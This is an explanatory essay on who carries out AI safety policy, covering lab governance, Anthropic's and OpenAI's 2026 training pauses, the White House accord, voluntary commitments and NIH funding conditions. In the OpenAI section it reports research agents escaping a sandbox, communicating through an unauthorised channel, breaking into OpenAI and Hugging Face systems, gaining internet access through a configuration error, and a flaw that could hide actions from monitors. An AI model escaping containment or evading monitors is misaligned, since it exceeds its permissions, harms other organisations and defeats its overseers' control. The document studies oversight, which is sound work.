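# Who implements an AI safety policy: treaty bodies, regulators, labs and funders

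## What it takes to carry out an AI safety policy

An AI safety policy is a rule, public commitment or spending programme that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms include large-scale cyberattacks, easier access to chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that their makers can no longer control. Most AI safety policies now concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, and the companies that train them, known in the field as labs.

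Every AI safety policy needs an implementer, the person or body that carries it out. The implementer can be a company's chief executive, a charitable foundation, a state attorney general, an office in Brussels or a team of treaty inspectors. Implementers differ in their legal powers, the information they can see and the companies they can bind, so the effect of a rule depends on who implements it.

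### Proposing, enacting and implementing

Anyone can propose that a government examine powerful AI models before their public release, including a researcher, a lab or a parliamentary committee. Enacting the proposal takes someone with the authority to adopt a rule. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to "covered frontier models" before release. The signature itself changed nothing at any lab, and carrying out the order fell to the agencies and to the lab staff who would have to provide the access.

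Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that most work on AI governance focuses on which rules to adopt. She thinks too little of it covers "legal infrastructure", her term for the institutions and processes that produce rules and put them into effect.

### The work that starts after enactment

The best account of implementation comes from research on regulating multinational firms. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, mapped the schemes through which states, companies and campaign groups try to hold these firms to standards on labour, human rights and the environment. Their companion article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010), divides regulation into rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication of compliance,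 and sanctions. Once a rule has been enacted, four tasks remain: turning it into a standard precise enough to apply, monitoring compliance, deciding whether a party broke the rule, and enforcing that decision.

The order of June 2026 shows how much work each task involves. The agencies have to define which models are covered and what access means, since a chat window and a copy of the model's internal parameters allow very different tests. They also have to find out that a covered model exists and is close to release. This is difficult because, as Hadfield points out, the United States keeps no register of AI models (China registers algorithms and chatbots), and officials largely know only what the companies have chosen to tell them. Then someone must judge compliance, which may be unclear if, for example, a lab offers only ten days with a cut-down version. The order provides little means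 of enforcement, because it rejects mandatory licensing and preclearance and leaves a lab free to decline.

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a stronger arrangement in July 2023. Any developer wanting to deploy a model larger than GPT-4, then the largest available, would have to register it with a national registry. The developer would disclose, in confidence, the model's computing power, data and number of parameters, the tests it had run, and what it knew of the model's capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so every buyer would have a reason to check registration, and foreign developers would have to register to gain access to the market. The government could also suspend a registration, and customers would then have to stop using the model.

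Registration is a clever design because one instrument handles most of the monitoring and much of the enforcement. But it applies to deployment, so a lab could lose its registration and keep training the same model. Hadfield lists purely internal use within a business as an open question.

### What each kind of actor lacks

Abbott and Snidal's main argument is that no single type of actor has everything needed to regulate cross-border business effectively. They hold that effective regulation requires several kinds of expertise, operational capacity (including money and staff), independence from the regulated firms, and representativeness, meaning that the regulator speaks for more than one narrow interest.

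| Type of actor | Strengths, according to Abbott and Snidal | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | Business expertise, managerial capacity | No independence; narrow economic interests |
| Campaign groups and other NGOs | Expertise on norms, ability to mobilise opinion, substantial independence | Little business expertise or money; doubtful representativeness |
| States acting across borders | Binding law at home | Limited information on business practice; less authority abroad; national bias |
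| Intergovernmental organisations | Less national bias than single states | Limited authority, resources and management capacity |

Their evidence comes from clothing factories and forests, though they add in a note that developed states have most of these competencies for domestic regulation. There is reason to doubt that this holds for frontier AI. If it did, choosing an implementer would be fairly easy, at least inside a rich country. A regulator who wants to know how a car behaves can buy one, take it apart and consult public science on what the parts do. Hadfield argues that academic and public-sector researchers cannot rebuild the largest AI models, and trade-secret law and employees' confidentiality duties cover much of how the labs made them. Even a rich state therefore starts without knowledge it would normally have.

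The obvious remedy is to combine several actors, which Abbott and Snidal favour. However, they found few schemes that joined states, firms and NGOs, and they attribute this to mutual suspicion and the expense of bargaining. In a later book, *The governor's dilemma*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues argue that governors always depend on agents, and that competent agents are hard to control because the governor needs what they contribute. Tight control, in turn, keeps agents from developing competence. A government faces this problem when it relies on a lab's own test results or on a few specialist testing firms.

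### Five points of comparison

Abbott and Snidal's list needs some adjusting for AI safety rules. Representativeness has more to do with whether an implementer deserves its power than with whether it can stop a model, and "operational capacity" covers too many different things. Five properties mostly determine whether an implementer can carry out an AI safety policy.

Legal authority is the power to make a rule binding and to punish a breach. An implementer may get it from a new statute or an existing one. LawAI, a legal research institute, has reviewed existing US powers that might apply to frontier AI. Those it rates as particularly promising are the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. An implementer can also lose authority. *The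 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, and how that oversight ended with the change of administration.

Reach is the set of developers and activities that an implementer can bind. It varies independently of authority. A chief executive, for example, has nearly complete authority over one company and none over its competitors. The activities covered matter as much as the developers, because an implementer with power over sales may have none over training.

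Access to information means being able to see test results, training plans and incident reports without depending on the lab's goodwill. Registration, inspection rights and legal protection for whistleblowers can all provide this access.

An implementer needs the expertise to understand the evidence and the speed to act while acting still makes a difference. Under the June 2026 order, the government has at most 30 days with a model. Treaties take longer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expected that binding conventions would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Hiring experts does not settle every question either, because experts can disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on machine learning, but, as Hadfield notes, Bengio and Hinton believe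 that AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun finds the idea ridiculous.

Independence is the ability to decide against a lab without losing money, career prospects or political support as a result. Companies might have reason to value it too. Abbott and Snidal argue that self-regulation is usually hard for outsiders to observe, which leaves room for cheating, so firms that sincerely keep their own rules struggle to be believed.

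The candidates for the job differ on all five:

- A lab's leadership can halt its own model at once, and nobody else's.
- A funder attaches conditions to its money and has a hold only on those who want the money.
- An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses to assess a lab's safety measures.
- A self-regulatory organisation takes its funds from an industry and enforces rules on its members, with a government agency supervising.
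- A US state can legislate for labs that do business there, unless federal law displaces its own (lawyers call this preemption).
- A national executive branch can turn existing powers on a lab quickly, and its successor can undo the result.
- The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task; the most capable carry extra duties.
- Existing international bodies assess, advise and convene, mostly without power to compel.
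- A treaty body with inspectors could verify that states keep an agreement, if states agreed to one.

### Best-shot and weakest-link policies

How much reach an implementer needs depends on the policy. Economists have a useful way of sorting this out, which starts from public goods: things that benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay, such as clean air. The textbook assumption was that the amount available, X, is simply the sum of what each member of the community contributes. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out two other possibilities. With x₁ to xₙ for the individual contributions, the three rules are:

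- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

If three labs contribute 8, 8 and 2 units, the community has 18 units under summation, where contributions add up, 2 under weakest-link, where the lowest contribution sets the level, and 8 under best-shot, where the highest does. Raising the lowest contribution from 2 to 8 quadruples the weakest-link level and leaves the best-shot level unchanged.

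Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied the same idea to states. Anomaly (2009), in a review of the book, gives these examples. One capable country can protect everybody from an asteroid by building a system to deflect it. Polio disappears only if every country eliminates it. Goods such as a stable climate fall between these two cases, because they need the efforts of most countries but not of small ones such as Monaco.

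Finding and publishing a safety method is a best-shot policy, because only one team has to succeed and any lab can then use the result. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint research project based on this reasoning. The implementer needs money and talent but hardly any reach. Getting every lab to use the method, however, is much closer to a weakest-link policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

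The clearest weakest-link policy is the stop rule, which requires labs to halt training and release of a model once tests show that it crosses an agreed danger threshold. If even one lab ignores the rule, that lab can still produce the dangerous model.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, concluded that when contributions are voluntary, undersupply of a public good is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in experiments and reported strong confirmation.

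Suppose a safeguard costs a lab 3 and the resulting protection is worth 5 to each of two labs. Under the weakest-link rule, both labs must pay to get any protection, and each gains 2. A lab that drops out saves 3 but loses 5, so it has no reason to drop out as long as it trusts the other to stay in. Under the best-shot rule, one lab's safeguard protects both, so each would rather let the other pay and get 5 for nothing. If the cost rises to 7, neither will pay alone, although the protection is worth 10 to the two together.

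This probably doesn't make the stop rule easy, because the formula leaves out what a lab may gain by continuing while its rival stops. If that gain is 4, a lab gets 4 by defecting against an obedient rival, 2 if both obey, 0 if both defect, and −3 if it obeys alone. Each lab does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Abbott and Snidal regard as the normal territory of regulation. Barrett likewise treats "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest links. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for defecting would make joint obedience stable again. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, similarly imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. Anomaly credits the sanctions with overcoming both the temptation to free-ride and the fear of being the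 only one to act.

Experts disagree about whether anyone can do the same for AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, found that papers on AI races largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that a country may sign an agreement but continue the work in a classified programme.

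An AI safety policy has to reach only a small number of countries and companies. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the development of advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of countries, and according to Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Nobody keeps an official count of frontier developers, and any figure depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still qualify. A rough count is ten, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and about as many in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

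## Lab leadership: pause pledges and pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

A lab's leaders are the first to implement almost any rule about its models. Their staff run the tests, and they can stop a training run without asking a court or a parliament. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training on safety grounds. That same year, Anthropic dropped a public pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

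### Who can overrule whom

A safety decision normally starts with staff testing whether a new model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. They compare the result with thresholds the company set in advance. Safety staff then advise an executive, who decides, and the board can step in.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision and can reject the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent board committee in 2024, with the power to delay a release until a model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025,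 the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and also makes grants.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees. Williams and Freund describe the other checks in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the chief executive. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the company's risk assessment when Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk that rivals' models already create, but they do not sign off on every model.

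Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have considerable formal powers, but they rely on the people they oversee to tell them about problems. They are also better placed to delay a release, which has a planned date, than to interrupt training, where problems can arise at any time. A board that enforces a safety policy can usually also change it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

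Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It made if-then commitments under which the company would adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of capability. The original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic cannot put those safeguards in place in time.

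This was close to the stop rule, with one company both writing and enforcing it. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

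Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it will maintain whatever others do and a more demanding list it recommends to the whole industry. The first includes the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, in use since May 2025. Security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) is now only on the second. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

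Anthropic (2026) admitted when it announced the change that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and it argued that no lab could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

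According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition". The company reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research, which is another instance of the prisoner's dilemma. Williams and Freund mention a second justification that deserves more attention than it got. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. Any implementer that assesses its own compliance has this problem.

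Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied, in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now regard safety commitments from any lab as worthless.

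Williams and Freund came round to the change after a negative first reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it will not keep. But they also think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. Nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge, because the company dropped it before reaching the levels at which it expected to fail.

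### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July 2026, when several models it was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a highly capable model used only for internal research and run with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) communicated through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) takes these figures from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

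The incident casts doubt on the idea that a lab knows its own models best. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's own technical report, reported that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

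OpenAI let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis on the same day as the company's own report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates left out most of the period in which staff could have caught the problem.

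On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and labs use it to teach models to carry out long pieces of work. OpenAI paused partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, its next flagship model, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

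During its partial pause in August, OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold and temporarily stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work in which they could run code or reach the internet. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

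The second pause began around 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Early reports gave a different cause. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the two. OpenAI's later account indicates that the internet access was the cause. The dates also support this, since the company said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the breach to 2 September, which does not fit an 11-day pause that began in response to it.

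The September pause is over, although OpenAI did not say so until 23 October. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws through which a model could have escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut its frontier training off from the internet. There is less outside confirmation. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

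During the second pause, OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by Exame, reported that the model had done worse in safety tests. Of all OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one looks most like the release half of a stop rule, because OpenAI did not release a model that had done badly in tests.

OpenAI presented the two training pauses as its own decisions, and no regulator ordered them. It is unclear what role the Foundation's safety committee played. OpenAI expects to pause again as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

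### Anthropic delays a model without a pledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026. In a second part, on 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. No accident had prompted the delay this time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend.

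Smaller research runs continued, as they had at OpenAI. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research into making its successors more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals.

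Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone also decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq.

But the same critic found the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed for the share sale on 26 October, as a risk that might cost it revenue. Securities law therefore provided a little of the verification that AI law does not yet provide, since a company faces legal penalties for lying in a prospectus, while a chief executive generally faces none for exaggerating in an essay.

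### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's September essay also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same the day the essay appeared. Embedded evaluators can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, while other outside testers often get only a finished model shortly before release.

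Anthropic named METR as the first evaluator with employee-level access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can then object in public without revealing what was redacted.

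METR probably had to bargain for these terms. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier lab. Large banks, he pointed out, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The labs also choose their own evaluators, which weakens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's choices include Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay for evaluation work and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of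 evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In his view, neither lab has fully provided that access, because both have intellectual property to protect.

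Letting embedded evaluators publish without the lab's permission makes them more independent. If METR had had evaluators inside OpenAI in May, someone without a stake in the company might have seen the early signs of the July incident. But embedded evaluators can only embarrass a company, not halt a model, so the arrangement still depends on the lab's leaders acting on what the evaluators tell them.

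### The White House accord

On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out, each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking or gaining access to systems by accident;
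- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they do not;
- an independent external auditor of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the team and the auditor and receives their reports.

All four layers deal with detecting problems and reporting them to the right people. None requires a company to stop training or withhold a model. A board committee might do so, but OpenAI's committee already had that power. The accord also appears to have no legal force. Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the accord, but El Cronista found nothing that would give it a role in enforcement.

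Of the six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest steps since then. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access in October, and OpenAI said its November agreements fulfilled the accord. But the chief executives of both labs had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, so it is hard to credit the accord with much of the change.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. These meetings may bring legal trouble, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. A joint promise to stop at a danger threshold would expose the labs to the same accusation, unless a government required the promise or gave them legal protection.

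Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless proposed something of the kind on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a ceiling for the capability of their models and not to pass it until they can monitor the models better. One of the measures he suggests is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text of N tokens, the calculation starts from the cross-entropy loss L:

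L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity is e^L, and a lower value means better prediction. Exame reported that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which would be perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.7 is about the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know which capabilities.

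The stop rule needs a number that a lab can measure during training, and a ceiling in these terms would provide one. But each lab uses different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining perplexity, so a lab could stay under the ceiling and still build a more dangerous model. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards for them, but no lab has yet announced an agreement on any.

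### How labs kept an earlier set of promises

The accord's predecessor is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 companies had done to keep these promises.

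The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

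The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord were in this group, and they did better than most. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, they were Google (76.7%), Meta (66.7%) and Nvidia (50.0%). The sixth, xAI, never made the 2023 commitments.

Companies did worst on some of the promises that matter most for dangerous models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives this commitment an average of 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but the lower figure must be right. Five companies scored above zero on the three indicators. The top three met two each, so the other two met one each, for a total of 8 points out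 of a possible 48, or 17%.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which is not quite the same as what they do. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a lab may have good reasons to keep its weight protections private. Some high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the others, but they may have been more careful from the start.

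Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did. They recommend precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with evidence that the public can check. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier commitments by requiring an external auditor, but it does not specify what the auditor must publish.

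### Fast to act and free to change course

Labs can stop training and internal use as well as sales, and no outside implementer can match their speed. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious action by a model. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company has since built a central system that can halt any research model within 35 seconds of the decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A second model monitors each frontier model during training and can order the halt itself.

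Keeping a model paused is difficult because competitors are close behind. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the gap between the leading US labs is rarely more than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If the front-runner is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead. A lab can occasionally pause for that long, but it would lose its position if it stopped indefinitely. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

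Both labs' policies account for this pressure. Since April 2025 OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic, by contrast, now starts with weaker safeguards than its old policy would have required and will adopt stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Under either policy, one careless competitor can lower the standard at a careful lab, so voluntary restraint behaves like a weakest-link policy even when each company writes its own rules.

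Amodei drew a similar conclusion about his own industry in November, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He asked Congress for mandatory audits, evaluators embedded in every frontier lab and a regulator that could ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous.

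## Funders: grants, conditions and funding bans

Amodei's proposals need an act of Congress, but a funder can often carry out a policy without one because it decides how to spend its own money. It can pay for safety work that nobody else would do, attach conditions to its grants, or refuse to fund research it considers too dangerous.

US government agencies have attached safety conditions to biology grants for decades, and in 2014 they stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Their record shows fairly clearly how far a funder's power extends. In AI safety, funders have mostly paid for research.

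### How NIH binds whole institutions

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, publishes guidelines for work with recombinant and synthetic DNA, in which scientists join pieces of genetic material or make them artificially. The guidelines are a condition of funding rather than a statute, and a university agrees to follow them when it accepts NIH money for this kind of research.

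If an institution receives any NIH support for such research, NIH (2024) requires all such research there to follow the guidelines, "irrespective of the source of funding". For example, if a university has one NIH-funded project in the field and ten funded by drug companies, all eleven fall under the guidelines. A violation in a company-funded project can lead NIH to suspend or end its own funding for such work at the university. NIH can also require the university to seek advance approval for every project in the field.

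Each institution must set up a biosafety committee, which does most of the daily work. A researcher first assesses the danger of the microbe, which NIH ranks in four risk groups, and then what the experiment will do to it. For riskier experiments, the committee must approve this assessment and the level of containment. A few of the most sensitive experiments also need approval from NIH's director. Scientists can begin some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee. Anyone may report a violation to NIH. The grant terms in NIH's *4.1.27 Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* also require committees to publish the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025.

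NIH therefore has monitors at every institution it funds in this field without employing them. But the committees belong to the institutions they monitor, so members may have to judge their own colleagues. NIH also cannot make a company follow the guidelines if it does this research entirely with its own money. The guidelines offer such companies only a procedure for complying voluntarily.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

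Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other biological agent new or stronger properties. Virologists might, for example, mutate a bird flu virus to find out whether it could spread between people. Supporters hope to recognise a dangerous strain before it evolves in nature, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research is supposed to prevent.

In 2014 two US government laboratories had accidents, one with anthrax and one with avian flu. On 17 October that year, the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funding for certain gain-of-function projects. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air.

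The government stopped ongoing work under contracts but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and wrote to the scientists in charge, according to a November Q&A by the U.S. Government (2014). The final number was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

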